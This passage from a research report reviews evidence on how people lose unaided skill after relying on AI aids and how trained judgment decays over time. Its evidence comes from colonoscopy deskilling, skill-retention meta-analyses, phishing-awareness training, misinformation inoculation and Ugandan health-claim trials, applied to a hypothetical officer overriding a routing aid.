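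Randomised experiments show that some loss of unaided performance can appear within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems either alone or with a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the larger arithmetic experiment, which analysed 585 people, the chatbot group solved 71 percent of these problems, compared with 77 percent for the group that had worked alone. An earlier version found a wider gap, 57 percent against 73 percent, but its exclusion rules may have left more weak students in the chatbot group.

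How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may be due to other differences between the groups.

These experiments have the comparison group that the news experiment lacked. They provide little evidence about decay, because the whole session took about 15 minutes. People also lost nothing by answering wrongly or skipping a problem, and in the earlier experiment those who had lost the chatbot skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent in the other group. Some of them had probably stopped trying rather than forgotten how to work with fractions. An officer who finds checking tedious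 after months of good advice might also stop trying, although her mistakes, unlike theirs, would have consequences.

The best-known evidence from professionals comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, whether the tool was switched on depended on the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence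 interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers did not randomise doctors to work with or without the tool, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the later period. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most, found per colonoscopy did not change. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and trends over time as other possible explanations. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also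 warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Other critics accepted the result but disputed what it meant. In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argued, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. For reliance training, that condition matters more than the reassurance, because clinicians must recognise that an aid is misleading in order to override it. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

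A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy.

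The two results conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp, which overlaps with the range of the Polish estimate. Their detection rate had also not improved while they had the tool, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the tool, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, and suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone.

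That would fit another feature of the Polish study, in which the doctors performed nearly half of the colonoscopies counted after the tool arrived (648 of 1,382) without AI. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget a skill within three months while still using it that often. A change of habit seems more plausible, such as waiting for the AI's marker instead of searching the whole image. An officer who uses her aid every day could develop a similar habit within weeks of a course, long before she forgot anything she learned there.

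## How fast trained skills fade without practice

An officer's habits may change within weeks, but forgetting tends to be slower. Researchers have measured it for over a century in skills from typing to tank gunnery, and have calculated averages in three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). In the largest, people lost about half of the accuracy they had gained from training after roughly six and a half months without practice. This figure is only a first guess for override skill, because it comes from physical skills such as CPR and golf.

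### Effect sizes

Researchers score skills in errors, seconds, percent correct and many other units. To combine the results, meta-analysts convert each loss into an effect size:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ, and a negative d means that people got worse. This d is different from d′, which measures override discrimination. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.5 means that someone who was average at the end of the course would now rank at the 31st percentile of the class's end-of-course scores, and a d of −1 means they would rank at the 16th.

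An effect size (d) does not directly show how many more errors people will miss, because it also depends on how much individuals vary. Suppose a group of officers catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations at the end of a course and 66 percent some months later. That fall gives a d of −1.4 if the officers' individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but only −0.7 if the standard deviation is 20 points.

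### Three meta-analyses

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. Its abstract reports a d of −0.01 immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without practice. A d of −1.4 means that the average person scored lower than about 92 percent of people had at the end of training. The abstract instead describes the average person as performing at less than 92 percent of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound modest.

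In the detailed results, skill does not decline steadily over time. The table gives Arthur and colleagues' average d for each retention interval, excluding 11 outliers, with the number of data points in brackets. The last column comes from Tatel's (2023) dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, which repeated the analysis on studies published by 1998, but only for skills that involve movement.

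| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks | Tatel, accuracy in movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | +0.02 (3) | none |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
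| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 results, people seem to have lost more after ten days than after two months, although forgetting should increase with time. This is probably because each row contains different experiments. For example, the people tested after ten days may have memorised nonsense syllables, and those tested after two months may have learned to assemble a machine gun. More than half of the data points come from intervals of a week or less, and only three come from intervals of more than a year. Those three average −1.27, not the −1.4 given in the abstract.

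Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts on organisational training. The average loss was much smaller, at −0.38, which would take an average trainee to about the 35th percentile. Loss was −0.08 within the first day and between −0.24 and −0.84 for longer periods, with no clear linear relationship to time. Yet when Wang analysed several features of the studies together, the length of non-use was one of the main predictors of loss. Both results could be right if the studies with long intervals happened to test skills that fade slowly. As Tatel points out, Wang had no data from intervals longer than 180 days, so the findings do not cover the gap between annual refreshers.

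The largest of the three is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), which grew out of the dissertation and covers 1,344 effects from 457 reports. Tatel and Ackerman fitted a line through all the retention intervals instead of sorting them into bins. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and measures that mix speed with accuracy each fell by 0.06. On average, people had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

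The dissertation, which uses almost the same data, shows where these figures come from. For accuracy, the fitted line is

loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months

and the average gain from training was 1.49 standard deviations. Half of that is about 0.75, which the line reaches a little after six months. The size of the gain matters as much as the monthly rate. Mixed measures start with a larger loss (0.58), and they take longer to lose half only because training improved them by 2.47 standard deviations. Had their gain been as small as the gain in accuracy, half of it would have gone in under three months.

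Nobody followed one group of people until they had lost half of what they learned. The average loss in accuracy comes from 829 effects and the average gain from 560, so the two averages are based on partly different studies. Long intervals are also still rare. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis, 29 were longer than six months and 14 were longer than a year.

Individual studies also vary widely around the line, and time without practice explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy losses between them. The line predicts a loss of 0.72 standard deviations after six months, but the true figure for a new skill could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 to a gain of 0.5. The slope is also somewhat uncertain. Accuracy losses grew 0.09 standard deviations a month faster in published studies than in unpublished ones, a difference as large as the average rate,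 although the unpublished studies showed larger losses overall.

### Straight lines and half-lives

Half of the gain is gone after 6.5 months, but this figure alone is not enough to tell whether the skill has a half-life or fades in a straight line. With a half-life of 6.5 months, the skill would lose half of whatever remained in each such period, so a quarter of the gain would be left after 13 months. If it instead lost the same amount every month, nothing would be left by then.

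| Months without practice | Gain left, straight line from 100% | Gain left, 6.5-month half-life | Gain left, Tatel's fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| 6 | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| 9 | 31% | 38% | 36% |
| 12 | 8% | 28% | 20% |
| 15 | 0% | 20% | 5% |

At six months, the three curves differ by no more than two percentage points, so the choice between them hardly matters to a unit that plans a refresher by then. At 12 months, the gain remaining under the half-life curve is more than three times that under the simple straight line. The invented convoy officer, whose course taught her to catch six more bad routes out of 20, would keep about 1.7 of those extra catches under the half-life curve and 0.5 under the straight line.

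Tatel concludes that skills decline in a straight line, but the evidence for this is thin. Curves fitted the speed and mixed data no better than a line did. They fitted the accuracy data better, but implied that people improve again at some point without practice, so Tatel reasonably rejected them. A curve that keeps falling but gradually flattens remains possible.

The fitted line suggests that skills fade quickly at first and then more slowly. At zero months, before anyone can have forgotten anything, it already shows a loss of 0.25, or about a sixth of the gain. Either people lose that much in the first days or weeks and then decline more slowly, or they need a few attempts to warm up whenever they return to a task. After two years, the line predicts a loss of 2.12, which is more than people gained from training. Since people are unlikely to end up worse than they were before training,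 the decline must slow down eventually. Earlier reviews had suggested the same pattern. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to test it, but their data were too lopsided for them to fit a curve.

Even a correct average curve might not describe any individual. If each officer forgot the rule about floods suddenly, but in a different month from the others, the group's average would still decline smoothly.

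### How a retest can hide a loss

People relearn during the retest, so their average score can hide how much skill they had lost. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt by over two feet and then leaves every other ball within six inches of the hole. Tatel used only the first attempt wherever a study reported it, but many studies gave just one overall score.

This may be one reason why so many studies found no loss. In 378 of the 1,352 effects in the dissertation, people scored higher at the retest than at the end of training. Most of these improvements came within a week, when the retest may have acted as more training, but 122 came later. Skills rarely improve without practice, so Tatel suspects that the reported averages understate the real loss.

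*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (Ackerman and Tatel, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people trained on two air traffic control tasks and two versions of a search task, then were retested a month later. Different ways of measuring and analysing the results biased conclusions about how much people had forgotten, particularly when they were relearning the tasks.

Tests of override skill are especially likely to overstate retention because people can relearn the skill during the test. The Berlin students learned almost as much from missing a single fault as from an hour of practice. On a real convoy, an officer could miss the first bad route before relearning anything.

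People can protect their accuracy by slowing down. An officer who needed 30 seconds per route at the end of the course might take two minutes at the retest and catch just as many errors, but she could no longer check 40 routes in an hour. Of the 122 later improvements, 16 came with a decline in the other measure, so that people were faster but less accurate, or the reverse. In studies that reported both measures, changes in speed and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.16). An examiner should therefore set the same time limit in both tests, or at least record how long each decision takes.

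A low retest score can overstate how much skill a person has lost, because people often recover a skill much faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the time saved "savings". Tatel describes how the researcher Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. If he was back at his old level by the end, he had saved 39 of the original 50 days, or 78 percent. Another researcher, Hill, retested his own typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these early experiments, people usually could not match their old scores at first, but they relearned in less time than the original training took.

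An officer's first attempt at a retest best predicts whether she would miss a bad route tomorrow. Her savings, meaning how much faster she relearns the skill than she first learned it, indicate how long her refresher needs to be. Even if her score has fallen back to its pre-course level, she may not need to repeat the whole course.

### Applying the averages to overrides

The case for expecting an officer to lose half of her override skill in about six and a half months rests on four premises:

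1. Accuracy is the right measure of override skill.
2. The officer does not practise the skill after the course.
3. Reliance training produces about as large a gain as the training in the pooled studies.
4. Override skill fades like the skills in those studies.

The premise about accuracy is largely sound, since an override is either right or wrong. But the percentage of correct responses can rise even as an officer lets more bad routes through, so a fall in d′ better matches the losses in the meta-analyses. If officers also have to check advice quickly, the 11-month figure for mixed measures might be a better guide, although more than 80 percent of those effects come from medical and dental tasks.

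Whether an officer goes without practice depends on her job. Adams may decline more slowly than the average because she still reads bridge reports. Baker seems to get no practice because she accepts everything the aid recommends. Her performance could fall faster than the average because her trust in the aid is growing, whereas the pooled studies measured the effect of leaving a skill unused. The averages also include some people who used their skill occasionally and stayed more accurate, so the rate for people with no practice at all is probably somewhat higher than 0.08.

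The size of the gain varies with the type of reliance training. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the gap between students who had practised with failures and those who had only heard a warning corresponds to about 1.8 standard deviations on a bell curve for the first overlooked fault, close to the average gain of 1.49. The early failure in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues produced a gap of about 0.9. Both figures are rough because they come from small groups and compare trained students with others rather than with their own earlier scores. The sceptical instructions that Peters and Scharlau tested produced no gain.

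It is unclear whether a smaller gain would fade sooner. If people lose a fixed share of what they learned, someone with a gain of 0.9 would still lose half of it in 6.5 months. If they lose a fixed number of standard deviations, half would be gone in less than three months and all of it in a little over eight, based on Tatel's line. Tatel tested whether the size of the gain affected the rate of loss, but reports only that the result was not illuminating.

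The most doubtful premise is that skill at overriding an aid fades like the skills in the 2025 review. Tatel and Ackerman covered only skills with a motor component, which the dissertation defines as learned actions that involve non-verbal movement. Its tasks include intubating patients, driving, juggling and loading firearms. It excludes multiple-choice tests, as well as visual search and letter detection, which earlier meta-analyses had included. Overriding an aid may take one mouse click. The difficult part is judging the evidence beforehand, and the review covers almost no tasks like that.

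About 60 percent of Arthur and colleagues' data came from cognitive tasks, and they found that people lost more skill on these than on physical tasks (−1.15 against −0.75). But they write that perceptual skills, meaning the ability to tell stimuli apart and classify them, were not a primary focus, and they suggest a separate analysis of whether such skills fade at a different rate. Spotting a bad route in a bridge report is closer to perceptual skills than to most of the tasks they pooled.

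It is unclear whether the estimate of 6.5 months is too long or too short. The larger losses on cognitive tasks suggest that it is too long, as do the first-week results, in which people lost a full standard deviation across all tasks but almost nothing in movement skills. But it may be too short, because Tatel found that accuracy fell by only about 0.05 standard deviations a month in real-world tasks, compared with 0.16 in artificial laboratory tasks. The small average loss in Wang's data also suggests that people retain job training fairly well. Nobody can combine these differences into a corrected figure, because they come from overlapping sets of studies and partly reflect the same features.

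A single rate may not suit override skill, because its parts are so different. The officer has to remember that the aid's road data lag after a flood. Opening the engineers' report before approving a route is a fixed routine, much like the preflight checks that Arthur and colleagues give as an example of a fixed-sequence task. The override threshold is hardly a skill, and it can move with experience even if the officer forgets nothing. The 6.5-month average is easiest to defend for the checking routine, which at least consists of actions in a set order, and hardest to defend for judging whether the report shows that the route is bad. A closer comparison for that judgment is with people who learned to spot phishing emails or false claims and took another test months later.

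## How long trained judgment about claims, emails and forecasts lasts

People who learned to spot phishing emails lost about half of their gain within four months, but Ugandan pupils who learned to judge health claims kept most of theirs for a year. Both skills resemble overriding an AI aid more than CPR or golf does. The pupils practised far more in training, which may explain much of the difference, though no experiment has isolated the effect of practice.

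### Phishing tests after a tutorial

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to click a harmful link, open an infected file or hand over a password. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed the staff of a German state survey office for a year after a compulsory tutorial. The tutorial lasted three to four hours and covered phishing and two other security topics. Instructors showed example emails one at a time, asked the audience whether each was genuine, and then explained the answer.

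The researchers tested volunteers on 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing, and calculated d′ and c as if each phishing email were wrong advice. Different employees took the test at each delay, so no one in the table had practised on an earlier test. The comparison group was 72 employees tested before the tutorial, and the study had no untrained control group at the later dates.

| Time of test | People tested | d′ | Share of the gain left |
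|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | none yet |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

The threshold c stayed within 0.15 of zero throughout, so the tutorial taught people to tell phishing from genuine emails rather than to distrust email in general. The later decline was also in this ability.

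Reinheimer and colleagues recommend a reminder after six months, because by then employees were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. But that group had only 37 people, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the benefit had gone. The 161 people tested between four and twelve months had an average d′ of about 1.48, and the increase from the original 1.11 is unlikely to be due to chance (p is roughly .02). The results are more consistent with a steep loss in the first four months and a much slower one afterwards than with a complete loss by month six.

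Trained judgment about phishing emails faded faster at first than the movement skills in Tatel's analysis, then more slowly. On Tatel's line for accuracy, 62 percent of the gain remains after four months and 20 percent after twelve. The phishing groups are too small to establish the shape of the curve, but they suggest that a half-life of 6.5 months may be too long for this sort of judgment.

### Clicks at work

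Employees in the German test knew they were looking for phishing, and the screenshots already showed the address behind each link, so they had to judge the evidence but not remember to look for it.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured how 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health responded to simulated phishing emails, which arrived in their own inboxes about once a month for eight months. Employees also had to complete online security training every year. Their due dates were spread throughout the year, so in any given month some had just finished the course and others had finished it 11 months earlier. If the course protected people and the protection faded, those who had trained longer ago should have clicked on more of the emails.

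Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of a click by 0.998 (95 percent confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). Over a year, that would lower the odds by about 2 percent, whereas forgetting would raise them.

The flat line could mean either that the employees remembered the course perfectly or that the course had no effect. Ho and colleagues had no group that had never taken the course, so they could not measure what it taught. They take the result as a sign that the course gave no significant protection.

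The experiment also tested a second kind of training, this time with a control group. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw either one of four training pages or, in the control group, an error message. Those who were shown training failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email made a far larger difference, with click rates ranging from under 2 percent for a message about an Outlook password to 31 percent for one about vacation policy.

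One reason for the small effect is that few employees studied the training pages, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive page had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one but did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who finished a static page had no such advantage, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

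*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tracked 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months. According to Ho and colleagues, people in that experiment who received training after clicking in a phishing test later failed more tests than people who received no training. In a smaller follow-up by the experiment's lead researcher, trained employees did no better than employees who had only received an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. The training may therefore mostly have reminded people of the threat, which would make them more suspicious of all emails without making them better at telling phishing from genuine ones. Click rates can't confirm this because they don't show how often people rejected genuine emails.

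The German and American results are compatible, because the courses differed and the researchers measured different things. Someone who can recognise a false address may still not look at it on a busy morning. Similarly, an officer might pass a retest when she knows she is being tested, then approve the next bad route without opening the bridge report.

### Misinformation and the effect of being tested

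Psychologists call training "inoculation" when it shows people weakened examples of the tricks used in misinformation so that they recognise those tricks later. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* reports three experiments, with 151, 194 and 170 people, in which participants played either Bad News, a game based on this idea, or Tetris. They then rated the reliability of news headlines, some of which used a manipulation technique.

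In one experiment, researchers tested people at regular intervals, and the effect of training lasted for at least three months. In another, without the regular tests, the effect had stopped being significant within two months. In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) used a video and a game in two studies, of 503 and 673 people, and found that the effects faded quickly unless people took a test straight after the training.

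Decay is hard to measure because the test at the end of the course seems to slow forgetting. The German study avoided this problem by testing different people each time, so the employees tested at four months had taken no test after the tutorial. That may partly explain the steep early loss it found. A force that examines every officer at the end of a course might see a slower decline.

A later test without training seems to help less. Twenty of the German employees tested at six months took the test again at twelve, and their d′ was 1.44, no better than the 1.55 of those tested for the first time at twelve months. With so few people, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

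Lower ratings for misleading headlines could also reflect general suspicion rather than better discrimination, unless ratings of honest headlines fall by less.

A retest that reuses the same questions can also make training look more effective than it is. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied 434 women with low literacy in suburban India. Most watched a 12-minute AI-generated video that corrected ten false beliefs about women's health, while a control group saw no video. The presenter looked like a woman from the viewers' community in one version and like a Western woman in the other. Interviewers asked about the women's beliefs before and after the video, then again two and three weeks later, each time adding claims not used in earlier interviews.

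The gains lasted the full three weeks. But in the group with the local presenter, the video moved women 30 percent of the way towards fully rejecting the claims they had been asked about beforehand, and only 16 percent of the way on claims they had not been asked about. Some of the new claims may have been harder to correct. Even so, an examiner who uses the same bad routes in every test could conclude that a course is nearly twice as effective as it is on new routes.

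The three-week effect is also weak evidence of a lasting skill, because the video told viewers which beliefs were false and they could do well by remembering the answers. The score measured only how firmly they rejected false claims, not whether they had also become more doubtful about true ones.

### Health claims in Uganda

Two linked trials in Uganda taught people general rules for judging claims about medical treatments, such as the rule that long, widespread use does not prove a treatment safe. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 120 schools either to carry on as usual or to give their fifth-year pupils nine 80-minute lessons with a comic-style textbook, exercises and class activities. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020)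 reports a trial that randomly assigned 675 parents to hear either a podcast that taught similar rules or ordinary public health announcements, over seven to ten weeks.

Both groups took a multiple-choice test soon after the training and the same test a year later. The scores are average percentages of correct answers, and the gaps are statistically adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Training | Time of test | Trained | Control | Gap |
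|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons, pupils | Soon after | 62.4 | 43.1 | 20.0 |
| Lessons, pupils | A year later | 68.7 | 53.0 | 16.7 |
| Podcast, parents | Soon after | 67.8 | 52.4 | 15.5 |
| Podcast, parents | A year later | 58.9 | 52.6 | 6.7 |

After a year, the pupils still had 84 percent of their original advantage over the control group, while the parents had 43 percent of theirs. Semakula and colleagues report 71 percent for the parents because they compare the trained parents' two scores, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. Their figure therefore includes answers the parents could have given without the podcast. The same method gives 127 percent retention for the pupils, which must include things they learned elsewhere during the year.

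The untrained pupils improved by ten points. The reason is unclear, but another year of school seems more likely than having seen the test before, because the untrained parents also took the same test twice and their average hardly changed. A control group in reliance training would similarly show how much officers learn from an extra year in the job.

The pupils' result is less certain because only 62 percent of the trained pupils and 45 percent of the others took the later test. When Nsangi and colleagues recalculated the first results without the pupils who later dropped out, they found a similar effect, so dropout probably does not explain the change over the year. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, the gap after a year would still be 6.4 points.

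Trials of a ten-lesson course in secondary schools also found benefits after a year. In Rwanda, 50.5 percent of trained students passed the test a year later, compared with 19.5 percent of the control group, according to *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. In Kenya, the share of trained students who passed fell from 61.7 percent just after the lessons to 53.2 percent a year later, according to *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*.

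None of these scores can distinguish a better ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones from a greater suspicion of all claims. Most of the rules are reasons to doubt a claim, so a pupil who had only become more sceptical might gain marks on some questions. The tests also gave people a claim and asked them to assess it, much as the German study did with screenshots.

The Ugandan pupils answered questions about whether they would check claims themselves, with mixed results. Soon after the lessons, the share who said they were likely to find out whether a claim was based on research was 10.8 percentage points higher than in the control group. A year later, the difference was 2.6 points and no longer significant. They were still more willing than the control group to ask what a claim was based on, by 8.1 points. Stated intentions are poor evidence of behaviour, but part of the checking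 habit may have faded while the ability to judge claims held up.

### Cognitive bias and forecasting

Few studies have tested how long people retain training against cognitive biases, such as looking only for evidence that supports their existing beliefs. A 2021 review by Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that adequately tested people two weeks or more after the training. Most used games designed to reduce bias, and the effects generally lasted until the retest. But only one study examined whether people could apply what they had learned in a different setting. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to expect the training to improve real-life decisions.

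The best evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour, and these volunteers made more accurate forecasts than untrained ones over the following tournament year.

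The benefit of an hour of training lasted a year, but the volunteers spent that year forecasting and received scores as events unfolded. The tournament therefore doesn't measure how long the benefit lasts without practice. Its accuracy score also combines the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones with the ability to state a suitable level of confidence, so scores can improve even if only the second ability does.

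### Why some gains last longer

Long courses have mostly done better than short ones. The Ugandan pupils had 12 hours of lessons, while the German employees had three or four hours to cover three topics. Rani and colleagues cite two media-literacy programmes in the Indian state of Bihar. An hour of in-person training had no effect, but a classroom course of several months still had an effect four months later. However, parents lost more than half of their gain from the podcast, which ran for seven to ten weeks, so spreading training over many weeks is not enough to make gains last.

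Teaching rules rather than examples may be necessary for judging new cases, because a rule also applies to claims that nobody discussed in class, but it may not explain why the pupils' skill lasted. Eight of the nine rules in the parents' podcast were also in the pupils' lessons, yet the parents' knowledge faded much faster. The German tutorial also taught rules, such as how to find the real destination of a link.

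Pupils learned the rules through exercises and activities with a teacher, while parents mostly listened. Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice could reduce the loss. That is plausible, but the pupils were also children in school, while the parents were in their late thirties on average and nearly half had no more than primary education. A fair test would give both kinds of training to similar groups of people.

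Practice after the course is harder to compare, because none of the trials recorded how much people got. Ugandan parents hear health claims and German employees receive phishing emails, but they may rarely learn whether they judged one correctly. The forecasters learned the answers to many of their questions. The convoy officer rarely gets feedback on a wrong route, so her situation is much more like that of the parents and employees.

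The experiments with and without repeated tests come closest to isolating a cause. They suggest that some of the longest-lasting effects lasted partly because researchers kept testing the participants. The Ugandan results are therefore limited evidence about a course taught without tests, because everyone in the follow-up had taken the first test.

### The closest comparison to AI advice

Spotting phishing emails is the closest match for deciding when to override an aid. Like an officer reviewing an aid's routes, an employee reading email has to pick out a few bad items among many sound ones, usually while busy with something else, and the evidence against a bad one is often a click away. The health trials are a better comparison for knowing where an aid tends to fail, because they taught general reasons for doubt that people could recall and apply at their own pace.

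Phishing emails are an imperfect comparison for AI errors. Criminals change their methods when people catch on, whereas an AI aid may repeat the same kind of error until its developer updates it, which could make AI errors easier to learn. On the other hand, an officer has good reason to trust an aid that has been right all month, and so may be less wary of it than employees are of an unexpected email.

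If override discrimination faded like the German employees' discrimination, the officer would lose half of her gain in about four months, and her d′ would fall from 2.12 to about 1.70. With her threshold unchanged, she would catch about 15 of 20 bad routes instead of 16, and reject about 11 of 80 good ones instead of 8. A commander would struggle to notice that change in ordinary work. The hospital results suggest a larger risk, which is that she stops looking at the evidence and catches far fewer bad routes, even if she could still judge the evidence well in a test.

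## Which features of a skill and its training predict decay

Of the four parts of override skill, the checking routine will probably fade first, and the ability to judge the evidence will probably last longest. This order is only a best guess based on research into which features of a skill make people forget it, and the meta-analyses disagree about some of those features.

The table compares their results. Each pair lists first the kind of task that researchers expected people to remember longer. Wang and Arthur and colleagues report average changes, measured in standard deviations, across all lengths of time without practice. A kind of task can therefore look easy to forget because researchers waited longer to retest it. Tatel avoided this problem by testing whether each feature changed the monthly rate of loss. Tatel's dissertation is also the source of the Wang figures.

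| Kinds of task | Arthur and colleagues, average change | Wang, average change | Tatel, loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical / cognitive | −0.75 / −1.15 | +0.23 / −0.35 | not tested |
| Speed / accuracy | −0.32 / −1.00 | no figure | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| Real-world / artificial | −0.93 / −0.98 | no figure | 0.05 / 0.16 (accuracy) |
| Open-loop / closed-loop | −1.04 / −0.71 | −0.30 / −0.44 | no difference (accuracy) |
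| Many steps / few steps | not tested | −0.26 / −0.50 | slower with many steps (accuracy) |

### Cognitive tasks and accuracy

Cognitive tasks depend on perception, problem-solving and decisions, while physical tasks depend on strength, endurance and coordination. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed during the gap and found that physical skills held up better, as they had predicted for skills that aren't rehearsed. Wang's results agree, and people even improved slightly on tasks with high physical and low cognitive demands. Some psychologists have argued that cognitive skills should last longer, but their argument relies on people being able to rehearse those skills in their heads.

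Override skill is almost entirely cognitive, which is a reason to expect it to fade quickly. But an officer can rehearse part of it without the software, for example when she hears about a flood on the news and remembers that her routing aid will be a week behind. The 1998 figures don't include people who rehearsed like this.

In the 1998 data, people lost three times as much accuracy as speed, which seems worrying for an officer whose job is to judge routes correctly. Arthur and colleagues suggest that accuracy reaches its ceiling too early in training. When a trainee makes no errors, she seems to have mastered the task, so the instructor stops the training even though the trainee is still learning and would keep getting faster.

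Tatel found a much smaller difference in movement skills, and it could easily be due to chance. Tatel also objects to treating speed and accuracy as two kinds of task, because anyone can gain accuracy by slowing down. Accuracy fell 0.08 standard deviations a month faster in experiments where people were asked for speed, or for both speed and accuracy, than in experiments where they were asked for accuracy alone. Instructions are unlikely to change how fast people forget, so they probably changed how people balanced speed and accuracy. An examiner who tells officers to "be careful" at the end of the course and to "work at normal speed" six months later could mistake the effect of the instructions for decay.

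### Fixed sequences and complex tasks

A closed-loop task is a fixed sequence with a clear end, such as opening the bridge report before approving a route. An open-loop task, such as steering or problem-solving, has no set end and needs constant adjustment. Working out what the report means for a particular convoy is closer to an open-loop task.

Earlier reviews had concluded that open-loop skills last longer, perhaps because people get more practice by repeating the same actions many times within each attempt. Wang's results fit that view, but Arthur and colleagues found the opposite. They suspected that their mix of tasks caused this, and their counts support the suspicion. Cognitive tasks made up 71 percent of the open-loop data points but only 41 percent of the closed-loop ones, and accuracy scores made up 90 percent and 64 percent, respectively. If both features had the average effects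 shown in the table, these imbalances alone would produce a gap of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly all of the 0.33 that Arthur and colleagues found.

Tatel's results suggest that closed-loop skills fade at most somewhat faster than open-loop skills. Accuracy declined at the same rate in both. On measures that combined speed and accuracy, closed-loop skills faded faster by 0.11 standard deviations a month, but most of those data came from medical and dental tasks. Tatel also questions whether the distinction fits real jobs, since a surgeon follows fixed steps at some moments and adapts continuously at others.

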